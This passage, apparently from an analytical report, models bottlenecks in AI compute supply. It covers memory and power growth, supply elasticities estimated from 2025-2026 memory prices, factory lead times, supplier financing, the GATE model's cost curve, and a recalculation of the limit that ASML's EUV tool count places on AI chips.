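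The *slowest growth rate* is the weakest sign, because a factor that grows slowly from a high level may not bind for years. It is probably also the most tempting, because growth rates are easy to find. Suppose that, in the invented example, memory grows 28% a year, power 15%, and logic and packaging 45%. Power grows slowest, but memory still limits output to 15.4 million chips after one year and 19.7 million after two. Power doesn't bind until the third year, when it limits output to 22.8 million.

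### What a single bottleneck leaves out

A teaching model for Stanford's course MS&E 435 uses growth rates of 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth, 15% for energy and 35% for networking. It takes the smallest as the growth rate of usable compute, so energy is the bottleneck in the model. Supply grows 15% a year while demand grows 310%.

This calculation ignores levels and also compares quantities in different units. Chip production is measured in operations per second and energy in units of power, and newer chips perform more operations per watt. Epoch AI found that this efficiency improved about 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, 15% annual growth in power would support 47% annual growth in computing (1.15 × 1.28 = 1.47). Energy would then be the fastest-growing of the four factors instead of the slowest, and memory bandwidth would become the bottleneck. But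 the model's figure for memory bandwidth describes how much each generation of chips improves, not how much bandwidth the whole industry adds.

The course notes call the model a "pedagogical toy" and list its main simplifications. It treats the factors as independent, although more chips need more energy. It allows only one bottleneck at a time, does not separate training from serving users, and smooths uneven progress into yearly averages. It also ignores geography, which can change the answer even when every world total is correct. Suppose region A receives 8 million chips and has power for 5 million, while region B receives 4 million and has power for 10 million. The totals are 12 million chips and power for 15 million, so the minimum rule gives 12 million running chips. But only 9 million can run, because power binds in region A and chips bind in region B.

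Bottlenecks also move, sometimes quickly. *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (Rahman, McCreadie and colleagues, 2026) followed 22 batches of wafers for two months through a factory run by the disk-drive maker Seagate. The worst delays moved from depositing insulating layers to inspection. An index that combined five signs, including queues, rework and variability, had a correlation of 0.80 with each step's contribution to production time, compared with 0.60 for a simpler method based on processing and waiting times. Some of that correlation is automatic because queueing is part of production time, and 22 batches is a small sample, but the study still gives a reason to check several signs at once.

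Over longer periods, a modeller can apply the minimum rule to each year separately. spiceoogway's *Supply Capacity Model* (2026) gives an example of the output. An automated pipeline wrote it, and about 18% of its assumptions are round-number placeholders, so its dates are not evidence about the real industry. In the baseline scenario, capital spending binds until 2036 and chips bind from 2037. With more capital, chips bind until 2027, capital from 2028 to 2034, and chips again after that. A list like this doesn't show how close the next constraint is to binding. If capital could support 100 million chips and chipmakers could supply 101 million, a small revision to either figure could change which constraint binds but would barely change output. The modeller should therefore also report the gap to the next constraint.

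### Bottleneck or source of uncertainty

The factor that most often limits output can differ from the one that makes the forecast uncertain. Suppose there is enough memory for exactly 12 million chips, packaging for 14 million and logic for 20 million, while power is equally likely to be enough for any number from 8 million to 22 million. Memory binds in 71% of draws, but output ranges from 8 million to 12 million, and all of that spread comes from uncertainty about power. Expanding memory would therefore usually increase output, while a better estimate of power would narrow the forecast.

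Sometimes one factor is both, as memory is in the earlier simulation with four independent ranges. Learning that memory was exactly 12 million would cut the standard deviation of output from 1.4 million to 0.5 million.

In its 2024 study of training runs in 2030, Epoch AI judged power and chip production to be the "most binding" constraints and data to be the most uncertain. By its estimates, power would allow runs of between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ operations, while data would allow between 6 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³². Most of the range for data is above the most that power would allow, so whether the true data limit is 10³¹ or 10³² makes no difference to the forecast. Research on data would improve the forecast most by showing whether the values at the bottom of the range are realistic.

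A standard sensitivity test changes every input by the same factor, so it measures how strongly each input affects the outcome but not how uncertain the input is. In spiceoogway's model, doubling chip shipments raises computing power in 2040 by about half before capital becomes the binding constraint, and doubling data-centre power has no effect. But the model's chip stock for 2030 is based on an Epoch AI estimate that runs from 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, a far wider range than a halving or a doubling covers. To find the main source of uncertainty, the modeller has to vary each input over its own range, then fix one input at a time and measure how much the spread of results shrinks.

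## How supply responds to spending, and how long it takes

In the examples so far, the modeller expanded memory production by entering a larger number. Real suppliers expand when customers pay them to, and doubling spending rarely doubles the amount of memory bought, because the extra demand also raises the price. If a network has a node for spending, the modeller has to decide how much of each increase in spending goes to a larger quantity and how much to a higher price.

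### From spending to quantity

The split depends on the supply elasticity ε, the percentage change in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one percent. If ε is constant, the quantity Q at price P is

Q = A × P^ε

where A is a constant. Spending S is price times quantity, so

S = P × Q = A × P^(1+ε)

Price is therefore proportional to S^(1/(1+ε)). Substituting this into the first equation makes quantity proportional to S^(ε/(1+ε)). One percent more spending raises quantity by ε/(1+ε) percent and price by 1/(1+ε) percent.

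At ε = 0.5, the exponent is 1/3 for quantity and 2/3 for price. Doubling spending therefore buys 2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26 times as much, at 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59 times the price.

| Supply elasticity | Extra quantity from doubled spending | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% |

At a supply elasticity of ε = 0.5, the price would have to quadruple for the quantity to double, so buyers would spend eight times as much.

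AI companies face a different elasticity from the market as a whole, because they can also outbid other customers. Suppose they buy a share *s* of the supply, and other customers cut their purchases by η percent for each percent the price rises. A one percent rise then adds ε percent to total output and frees η percent of what the others were buying. Measured against the AI companies' own purchases, the elasticity is

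(ε + (1 − s) × η) / s

When a product's total output is fixed (ε = 0) and η is 0.5, the supply elasticity AI companies face depends on how much of the product they already buy. If they buy 11%, roughly their share of leading-edge logic, the elasticity is 4, and doubling their spending gets them 74% more of the product. If they buy 90%, as with HBM, the elasticity is below 0.06, and doubling their spending gets them only 4% more.

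### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

The memory market allows a rough test of how supply responds to price, because demand rose so suddenly. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives, was about five times its level a year earlier, but suppliers shipped only 14% more bits (Choi 2026, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*). The average price per bit must therefore have risen about 4.4-fold, which gives a price elasticity of supply of about 0.09 (ln 1.14 / ln 4.4).

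The change from the previous quarter implies a higher elasticity, 0.4, because bits rose by 6% and the price by 16%. Suppliers have less time to respond in three months than in twelve, so at least one of these estimates must also reflect something other than their response to price.

Some of the growth in NAND shipments would probably have happened anyway, because of better processes and factories planned earlier. If shipments would have grown by 10% over the year at the old price, the price rise added less than 4%, and the yearly elasticity falls to about 0.02. Choi also finds that sales shifted towards expensive drives for data centres, which raises the average price even if no single product costs more. Correcting for that shift would raise the estimated elasticity somewhat.

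The figures for DRAM, which includes HBM, are less complete. Industry revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Global DRAM Market Poised for Strong Price Surge in Late 2025* (2025). A year later it was $192.6 billion, 4.7 times as much, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Shipments rose 4% from the previous quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元 同比大增369%* (2026). TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that 4% alongside the yearly rise in revenue, but the two cover different periods, so a modeller can't calculate the elasticity from them. If shipments grew by 25% over the year, about the rate SK Hynix expects for 2027, the elasticity was 0.17.

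The measured elasticity can be negative over short periods. In the last quarter of 2025, Micron's DRAM prices rose about 17% while its shipments fell about 4%, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. A higher price doesn't make a factory produce less, but TelecomLead reports that suppliers' inventories were close to zero by then, so they could no longer add to their output by selling from stock.

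HBM is an exception to the pattern, because AI companies were evidently getting much more of it without paying more per gigabyte. HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while revenue from DDR, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs, rose by 500%, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Yet HBM prices in the second quarter were lower than a year earlier, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026).

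Much of the scarcity raised the price of ordinary DRAM instead, because manufacturers had shifted wafers from it to HBM. That is a good reason to give the two products separate nodes, linked through the wafers they share. The price of HBM seems to follow with a delay. TrendForce expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). That is $24 to $44 per gigabyte, compared with about $15 per gigabyte for the memory in a B200.

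### Lead times

Supply responds slowly because most of the added capacity has to be built first. The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* (April 2026) gives two to three years for a new TSMC factory. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The *International AI Safety Report* gives three to five years, probably because it includes more of the planning before construction or the rise to full output afterwards.

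| Expansion | Typical lead time |
|---|---|
| EUV tools | One to two years, judging by ASML's plans for 2027 and 2028 |
| Chip or memory factory | Two to three years |
| Gigawatt-scale data centre | About two years |
| Grid connection for a new American power plant | About five years |

Equipping an existing building is quicker than building a new factory. SK Hynix planned to bring its M15X plant to full capacity by the end of 2026, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026). Micron's new memory factories should open in 2027 and 2028, according to Supply Chain Connect's *AI Boom Drives a Memory Shortage*, and 凤凰网 cites a forecast that most of the industry's main new plants won't produce anything before 2028.

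Companies can build factories and data centres at the same time, so the total wait is the length of the longest chain of steps, not the sum of all the steps. If TSMC decided in December 2026 to build a factory, it would produce its first wafers between around the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. Packaging, sale and installation take roughly another six months, so the first chips would be running between mid-2029 and mid-2030. A data centre started on the same day would be ready before then. A new power plant to supply it might not have a grid connection until late 2031, which helps explain why developers increasingly generate their own electricity on site.

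The supply elasticity therefore rises with the time producers have to adjust. As an invented example, suppose that a lasting 1% rise in price increases memory output by 0.1% within a year, as producers run their lines harder. The increase reaches 0.3% after two years, because they have equipped some finished buildings, and 1% after four years, because new factories have opened. If spending doubles and stays doubled, buyers get 7% more memory after one year, 17% more after two and 41% more after four.

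The price first rises by 88%, then falls by a quarter from that peak, to 41% above its starting level, even though customers never cut their spending. A supplier that built a factory expecting the peak price to last would earn less than it planned.

Forecasts for 2027 fit this pattern loosely. SK Hynix expects DRAM market volume to grow by around 25%. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for general-purpose DRAM add up to a price rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Together, these forecasts imply an elasticity between 0.8 and 2.8, far above the 0.17 estimated for the previous year. However, Evertiq reports that long-term contracts with price ceilings cover nearly half of the volume customers buy. These ceilings hold the price down without adding supply, so the true elasticity is probably lower.

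### Why suppliers hold back

Supply is slow because of lead times, but also because suppliers have chosen to invest less than their customers. According to The Economist, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle plan capital spending of $677 billion in 2026, up 190% from $234 billion in 2024. About 50 of the largest makers of chips, chipmaking tools, servers, networking gear and cooling equipment plan to spend $223 billion, up only 45% from $153 billion.

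The cloud companies' figure includes the hardware they buy, at whatever price they pay for it, while the suppliers' figure is investment that adds to a stock of factories and equipment. The gap between the figures therefore doesn't mean that supply will grow by 45%. Suppose the stock is worth $1,000 billion and loses 10% of its value each year. Investing $153 billion makes it grow by 5.3%, and investing $223 billion makes it grow by 12.3%, so 45% more investment more than doubles the growth rate. But 12% a year would still be far too slow for customers who want to triple their purchases.

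TSMC planned about $55 billion of capital spending in 2026, 34% more than the year before. But as a share of its sales, capital spending has fallen from around half in 2022 to a third. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, says "there are no shortcuts" in response to complaints about tight supply.

Memory makers have more reason than most suppliers to be careful about expanding. For decades, according to Fortune (2026), price spikes have led them to overinvest, and the new supply has then made prices collapse. During the last collapse, in early 2023, the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*.

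A large supplier also lowers the price of its own products when it expands. If its market share is *m* and rivals keep their output unchanged, each extra dollar's worth of memory, valued at the current price, adds 1 − *m*/η dollars to its revenue, where η is the percentage by which customers cut their total purchases when the price rises by one percent. For Samsung, which has 38% of the DRAM market, another dollar's worth of memory adds only 24 cents if η is 0.5, and expanding reduces revenue if η is below 0.38. IDC (2026) attributes part of the shortage to "deliberate supply discipline" by producers that put profit ahead of volume. A producer might act this way without any agreement with its rivals, because expanding could add little to its revenue or even reduce it.

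A lack of money does not explain SK Hynix's limited supply. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports an operating margin of 80% and a plan to return about 100 trillion won, or roughly $75 billion, to shareholders for 2026. Some of the limits are technical. On the company's October earnings call, managers told investors that more factories don't automatically mean more supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and finer processes now add fewer bits per wafer than they used to (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

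### Prepayment and customer-funded factories

Customers can take on part of the supplier's risk. Suppose a factory costs $10 billion to build, and over its lifetime it earns $15 billion after running costs if demand lasts but only $2 billion if demand collapses. Ignoring interest, the supplier can expect to recover its cost only if it thinks demand has at least a 62% chance of lasting. If customers put down a $5 billion deposit that they lose if they don't buy, the required chance falls to 38%.

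If a customer pays for half the factory outright, the required chance falls further, to 23%. In practice, the customer would want cheaper or guaranteed chips in return. If those terms cut the supplier's earnings in the good case to $12 billion, the required chance would rise to 30%.

Contracts like these have become common. Micron has signed 26 agreements that require customers to pay even if they don't take the memory. The agreements account for about $150 billion of future sales, and some run to 2031, according to 鲍 (2026), in *美光电话会*. Customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Micron hardly needs the deposits to pay for construction, since it generated $33.2 billion of free cash flow in its last quarter, so they matter mainly because they make it expensive for a customer to break an agreement.

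Long-term contracts appear to be raising investment. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second, with most of the increase going into new factory buildings. Its finance chief gave the contracts as the reason. But deposits don't make factories any faster to build, and Micron expects memory to be scarcer in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

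Binding contracts also make demand easier to measure, since a buyer that has to pay has little reason to place phantom orders. SK Hynix has five-year agreements with 14 customers that cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The agreements are backed by deposits and keep prices within an agreed range. The company says that it is effectively sold out until 2029 and that customers want more than twice what it can supply. Those claims include orders still under negotiation, so a modeller should give them less weight than the contracted volume.

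In the network model, a deposit raises supply elasticity two or three years ahead but barely changes this year's. A customer that pays for its own production line also changes an allocation link. If EUV tools are scarce, its line may get tools that would otherwise have gone to someone else, so total output could rise by much less than the new line produces.

### GATE's single compute stock

*GATE* represents this whole process with one equation. It has a single stock of computing power, which grows through investment and loses 30% a year as chips fail or become obsolete. Fast expansion costs more per unit than slow expansion. Let *g* be the compute added per year as a fraction of the existing stock, τ a timescale in years, and χ an exponent. Rearranging GATE's equation gives the average cost of new compute, relative to its cost if expansion caused no difficulty at all:

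((1 + τg)^χ − 1) / (χτg)

The table uses an exponent of 4 and a timescale of two years. GATE works in continuous time, so *g* is an instantaneous yearly rate. When *g* is 0.3, new compute just replaces what wears out.

| World's stock of compute | *g* | Average cost, relative to no difficulty | Extra compute from doubled spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.3 | 2.3× | 44% |
| Doubles in a year | 1.0 | 10× | 28% |
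| Triples in a year | 1.4 | 19× | 26% |

When growth is very fast, total cost rises almost as the fourth power of the amount of compute added, so one percent more spending buys about a quarter of a percent more compute. The simple spending formula gives the same result at a supply elasticity of one third. GATE's curve is more flexible because its elasticity rises when growth slows.

There is little evidence for the curve. *GATE* justifies exponents above 2 by citing the time it takes to build chip factories and the difficulty of expanding the supply of specialised equipment. Those facts support a delay of about two years, but they don't show how steeply costs rise. A two-year delay is as compatible with an exponent of 2.5 as with one of 4. Fitting the exponent would require data on how prices changed as purchases grew, like the memory figures above.

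A rough check suggests 4 is rather high. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If growth then stopped, the average cost in the table would fall eightfold, from 19 to 2.3. A B200 sells for five to seven times what it costs to produce, so the price wouldn't fall that far even if Nvidia gave up its whole margin. TSMC and the memory makers would have to cut theirs too, which is conceivable given memory prices in 2026 but would be extreme.

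Merging the chain into one node also hides how the inputs combine. If chips need their inputs in fixed proportions and sell at cost, the supply elasticity of chips is

1 / Σ(sᵢ / εᵢ)

where sᵢ is the cost share of input *i* and εᵢ its own supply elasticity. Suppose memory is 63% of the cost with an elasticity of 0.2, and everything else has an elasticity of 2. The elasticity for chips is 0.30, whereas a simple average weighted by cost would be 0.87. Improving the supply of memory would raise the 0.30 a great deal and improving the rest would hardly change it, but GATE has no separate inputs to improve.

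GATE's equation also lets anyone who pays enough get compute immediately, while a real buyer can't get chips from an unfinished factory at any price. And the cost depends on how fast the stock of installed chips grows, not on the factories' capacity to make more, so a large installed stock makes the next expansion cheaper even if nobody has built a new production line.

These are reasonable simplifications for studying how automation affects the whole economy, which is GATE's purpose, but not for finding a bottleneck.

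### What pays for the spending

Spending depends on revenue, borrowing and what investors expect. Demand for computing power was strong in early 2026. The Economist reports that the number of tokens (chunks of text) models processed each week through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March. The price of renting an H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose by around 30% between November and April. Higher rental prices increase cloud companies' revenue from chips they have already paid for.

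Revenue has to cover all the spending eventually, but not right away. If equipment loses 30% of its value a year and investors want a 10% return, each dollar of equipment has to earn about 40 cents in its first year, after running costs. At that rate, the five companies' planned $677 billion would have to earn about $271 billion, and that covers only one year's purchases. The true figure is lower, because some of the money goes to buildings, which last much longer than chips. Better AI may raise revenue enough, but the companies have to commit the money before they know whether it will.

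Part of the money is borrowed. By late April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle had raised more than $100 billion of debt, about 15% of all five companies' planned spending for the year. Meta said it would lay off 10% of its staff to free up cash.

Cloud companies also finance their own customers. In April, Google agreed to invest $40 billion in Anthropic to help it meet its computing needs. If Anthropic spends some of that money on Google's cloud, it appears first as Google's investment and then as Google's revenue. A modeller who treated that revenue as independent evidence of demand would count the same money twice.

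Forecasters still expect spending to rise in 2027. SK Hynix expects the world's cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60%, though it would benefit if they did. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts a rise of 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, driven partly by memory prices. So prices also affect spending, because customers who can't do without memory spend more when its price rises.

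TrendForce estimates that DRAM and NAND will take 47% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With 2025 spending set to 100, total spending would be 198 in 2026 and 297 in 2027. Memory would take 93 and then 202, leaving 105 for everything else in 2026 and 95 in 2027. Spending on processors, buildings and power equipment would therefore fall 9% in 2027 even though total spending would rise 50%. A model that converts capital spending into chips at a fixed price would predict 50% more chips from the same forecast.

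## Working out the lithography limit

ASML's EUV tools could cap AI computing however much customers spend, because leading-edge chips need them and no other company sells them. In March 2026, Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, put a number on the cap. By his estimate, all the EUV tools in the world could make at most about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade, and he expects the limit to bind from 2028 or 2029. (A gigawatt of chips means enough to fill data centres that draw one gigawatt.)

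### From one gigawatt to 3.5 machines

Patel starts with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 patterned layers, about 20 of which require a pass through an EUV tool. He estimates 2 million passes for all the wafers but doesn't say how many each of the other types needs. In *Terafab*, the former ASML engineer fernandovd counts about 15 passes per wafer for the 5-nanometre-family process used to make Nvidia's B200. Applying that figure to Patel's 5-nanometre wafers leaves about 4.8 passes for each memory wafer.

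| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5-nanometre logic | 6,000 | 15 | 0.09 million |
| Memory | 170,000 | 4.8 | 0.81 million |

He then assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000 exposures a year

Two million exposures therefore take 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5. He counts 250 to 300 tools already in factories and expects ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts a year.

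At Patel's prices, 3.5 tools cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs about $50 billion. The tools also keep printing enough chips for another gigawatt every year, so chipmakers could afford to pay far more for them. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML now sees room to raise prices, though TSMC objects.

### Does a gigawatt need 2 million exposures?

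*Terafab* examines Elon Musk's plan for a chip complex that would produce a terawatt of computing a year. fernandovd estimates that a terawatt needs about 700 million exposures, or 0.7 million per gigawatt, which is about a third of Patel's number.

Part of the gap comes from yields. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 120 kilowatts, so a gigawatt runs 600,000 chips. fernandovd estimates about 25 finished chips per wafer, without allowing for packaging failures. Epoch AI's central yields for the B200 give only about 15, so 600,000 chips would need 40,000 wafers. Patel's figure of 61,000 logic wafers is about 50% higher, but it also seems to include the processors and network chips used with each Rubin, and Nvidia is moving most of those to the 3-nanometre process. His figure looks plausible, though perhaps somewhat high.

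Patel's memory figure of 0.81 million exposures per gigawatt has less support, because fernandovd leaves only 0.28 million for memory, ordinary processors and networking together. Memory is also likely to need more exposures in future. ASML (2026) told investors in July that the latest memory processes use more EUV layers than older ones. If each memory wafer came to need seven exposures, a gigawatt would take 2.4 million in total and the cap would fall by about 16%.

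### Why 65 wafers an hour and not 220

Two million exposures a year spread over 3.5 tools is 65 an hour per tool, counting every hour of the year. ASML's current model, the NXE:3800E, was rated at 220 an hour until ASML (2026) raised the rating to 230 in April. fernandovd assumes 220 an hour and 85% uptime, which gives 1.64 million exposures per tool per year, 2.8 times Patel's figure.

The rating applies to favourable conditions, which *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) lists as 96 full fields per wafer, a clean collector (the mirror that gathers the light) and a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. The dose is the energy the light delivers to the wafer. A higher dose reduces random printing defects but takes longer.

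ASML's specification for an older model, the NXE:3400C, shows how much longer a wafer takes at a higher dose. The machine handles at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 and 135 at a dose of 30, or 21.2 and 26.7 seconds per wafer. Each additional 10 millijoules therefore adds about 5.5 seconds, and roughly 10 seconds are spent on steps that don't depend on the dose, such as swapping wafers. If the NXE:3800E divides its time in the same proportions, doubling the dose to 60 cuts its speed from 220 wafers an hour to 136. A factory would need a dose of about 124 to reduce the speed to 75 wafers an hour by dose alone.

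A more moderate mixture also gives 65 wafers an hour, with a dose of 60, uptime of 90% and useful work for 53% of that uptime. The other 47% would be idle time, test wafers and rework. Repeated exposure of the same layer can't explain the gap, because Patel's 20 is a count of masks (the stencils for each exposure) and should already include the repeats.

Factory records suggest that the low rate is normal. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Fred Chen (2023) used ASML's totals to calculate that the average tool exposed 904 wafers a day in late 2022, or 38 an hour. The tool models then in use were rated at 112 to 160 wafers an hour, so the fleet was achieving about 28% of the middle rating, 135. Patel's rate is 31% of 220. Chen's average slightly understates the output of working tools because it includes machines that customers had received but not yet brought into use.

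Chen's two main explanations are that the tools sat idle more than 60% of the time, or that they ran at under 40 wafers an hour because of very high doses. The cap depends heavily on which is right, because factories could get more chips from idle tools they already own, whereas speeding up slow exposures would require a brighter light source. Individual tools can do better than the average. Maas and colleagues report one that averaged more than 2,900 wafers a day for a week, about three-quarters of its rating, and 51 tools that exceeded half a million wafers in 2022.

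A check against 2025 data favours Patel's estimate. *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Enverus that AI used 20% to 25% of the world's EUV exposures that year. About 280 tools were in place at the start of 2025, so AI used the equivalent of 56 to 70. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, those tools would have made 16 to 20 gigawatts of chips. At fernandovd's rate of output per tool, they would have made 46 to 57 gigawatts, which can't be right, since all the AI chips ever sold by then would draw about 30 gigawatts. The check may be partly circular, because Enverus could have used a similar throughput to estimate AI's share.

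Counting wafers gives a lower rate than Patel's 0.59 million exposures per tool. Epoch AI estimates that the world made about 3.8 million leading-edge logic wafers in 2025. At 15 to 20 exposures each, those wafers needed 57 to 76 million exposures. Even if memory chips needed as many again, the average tool made 0.4 to 0.54 million.

### Tools shipped and tools at work

ASML's announcements give yearly shipments, but chip output in a given year depends on all the tools in operation. The 110 tools that ASML might ship in 2028 would add about 31 gigawatts to the world's annual chip output for as long as they run.

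In April, ASML promised at least 60 low-NA tools for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027. Its July plan works out at about 65 and 85 for those years and 110 for 2028, with the 2028 figure still under study. By October, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026), the company was looking for ways to exceed the planned 2028 increase, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

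The table compares these plans with Patel's. For Patel's, it uses a starting stock of 275 and interpolated shipments for 2028 and 2029. For ASML's plan, it uses a starting stock of about 330, which is fernandovd's count for the end of 2025, and holds shipments at 110 after 2028.

| Year | Shipments, Patel | Year-end stock, Patel | Shipments, ASML's plan | Year-end stock, ASML's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
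| 2026 | 70 | 345 | 65 | 395 |
| 2027 | 80 | 425 | 85 | 480 |
| 2028 | 87 | 512 | 110 | 590 |
| 2029 | 93 | 605 | 110 | 700 |
| 2030 | 100 | 705 | 110 | 810 |

Patel divides the stock of tools at the end of 2030 by 3.5, but a tool delivered that December prints nothing that year. ASML assembles each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes months. The stock at the end of 2029 is therefore a better guide to what can work through 2030. With Patel's shipment figures, that stock is 605 tools, enough for 173 gigawatts. With ASML's newer plan, it is 700 tools, which brings the cap back to 200 gigawatts.

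### Recomputing the cap

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Cap on AI chips made in 2030 |
|---|---|
| 700 tools, all serving AI, 3.5 per gigawatt | 200 GW |
| ASML's shipments grow another 30% in 2029 | 209 GW |
| Half the tools serve AI | 100 GW |
| 30% of the tools serve AI | 60 GW |
| New tools are faster, as ASML plans | 210 to 250 GW |
| Every tool has a rating of 330 instead of 220 | 300 GW |
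| Every tool averages 220 an hour with 85% uptime | about 570 GW |
| Computing per watt grows 1.28× a year from 2026 | 200 GW, equal in computing to about 540 GW of Rubin chips |

The range for faster tools depends on which machines Patel's 75 an hour applies to. ASML expects its next model, the NXE:3800F, to reach 260 wafers an hour around 2028. If 75 is the rate for today's best model, the 220 tools shipped in 2028 and 2029 would be 13% faster and the average would rise by only 4%. But 190 of the roughly 330 tools in place at the end of 2025 had shipped by early 2023, when the best model was rated at 160. By a rough count, the whole fleet's rating averaged about 165, and ASML's plan would raise that to about 210. If Patel's rate applies to this older fleet, the cap rises by around a quarter.

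A much brighter light source will come too late to help in 2030. KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030* describes a 1,000-watt source, up from 600 watts today, that would allow 330 wafers an hour. It produces light by hitting about 100,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a laser, twice the current number. ASML expects to reach 330 wafers an hour in 2031, and most of the fleet would still be older machines.

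Improving computing per watt doesn't always increase the amount of computing that EUV tools can supply, because the tools limit the number of wafers rather than the number of watts. If a new design did the same work per wafer on half the power, the same tools would make only 100 gigawatts of chips a year, but those chips would do as much computing as before. The table's last row therefore assumes that the chips on each wafer continue to draw the same power. If they draw less, the gain in computing is smaller. Operations per wafer is a better measure than gigawatts for forecasting computing, though gigawatts are useful for planning power plants.

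Higher throughput per tool raises the cap the most, from 200 to about 570 gigawatts, but the factory records make most of that range implausible, at least without a big change in how factories run their tools. The share of tools that goes to AI matters more in practice, since anything from 30% to nearly all of them is conceivable, and the cap varies more than threefold over that range. ASML's latest plans would make the stock of tools at the end of 2029 about 16% larger than Patel's shipment figures imply. If AI gets half the tools, and the higher fleet speed and the gain in computing per watt are both included, the cap is about 125 gigawatts, with the same computing power as 340 gigawatts of Rubin chips.

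These figures also show roughly when the limit would bind. Patel expects America alone to add about 20 gigawatts of capacity in 2026. The computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5× a year, and dividing by the 1.28× annual gain in energy efficiency gives growth of about 1.95× a year in electrical power. At that rate, annual additions would reach 76 gigawatts in 2028, when half the tools could supply 69. They would reach 148 in 2029 and 289 in 2030, more than all the tools could supply. Patel's date of 2028 or 2029 is therefore reasonable if AI gets between half and all of the tools and demand keeps growing this fast.

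### The case that the limit is firm

ASML can't increase production unless its suppliers do too. Carl Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors that direct the light. Patel counts about 18 mirrors per tool and guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on them. fernandovd adds that the specialists who polish the mirrors take years to train. Trumpf makes the lasers, and ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes the light source. Doubling the output of tools means doubling the output of each of these parts, so the minimum rule also applies within ASML's supply chain.

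Past plans are another reason for doubt. Maas and colleagues presented a plan in 2023 to ship 90 EUV tools a year by 2025 or 2026. ASML delivered 48 in 2025 and expects about 65 in 2026. Weak orders may explain some of the shortfall, but they would not explain one in 2027, because the order book for that year was nearly full by July.

A second supplier is also unlikely to arrive in time. fernandovd cites a Reuters report of a Chinese prototype that could begin making chips in 2028. Patel expects China to have working EUV tools by 2030 but not to produce many of them, since ASML needed five to seven years to go from a working machine to mass production.

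One argument for a firm limit has weakened since March. Patel thought that even very aggressive expansion would bring ASML to little more than 100 tools a year by 2030, but the company now plans about 110 for 2028. It can do this in its existing cleanrooms, according to Statementdog's transcript of the July earnings call, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and it began building a second large campus in September. However, the total stock of tools changes slowly. Even if ASML doubled its 2029 shipments from 110 to 220, the 2030 cap would rise by only 31 gigawatts.

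### The case that it is soft

Factories can speed up the machines they already own. ASML says many of its upgrades are now mostly software, so they take little machine time and raise output at once. Speeding up 100 NXE:3800Es from 220 to 230 wafers an hour adds as much output as four or five more machines. The gain is small, but it comes years before a tool ordered today would arrive.

High-NA tools, a newer type of EUV machine that prints finer patterns, could reduce the number of exposures. ASML reports that customers have replaced three masks with one in tests, and Intel now uses the machines for some of its products. But High-NA tools are unlikely to change the total much soon, because ASML sold only one in the second quarter of 2026. Maas and colleagues also show that they share many modules with standard EUV tools, so building more of them could mean building fewer standard tools.

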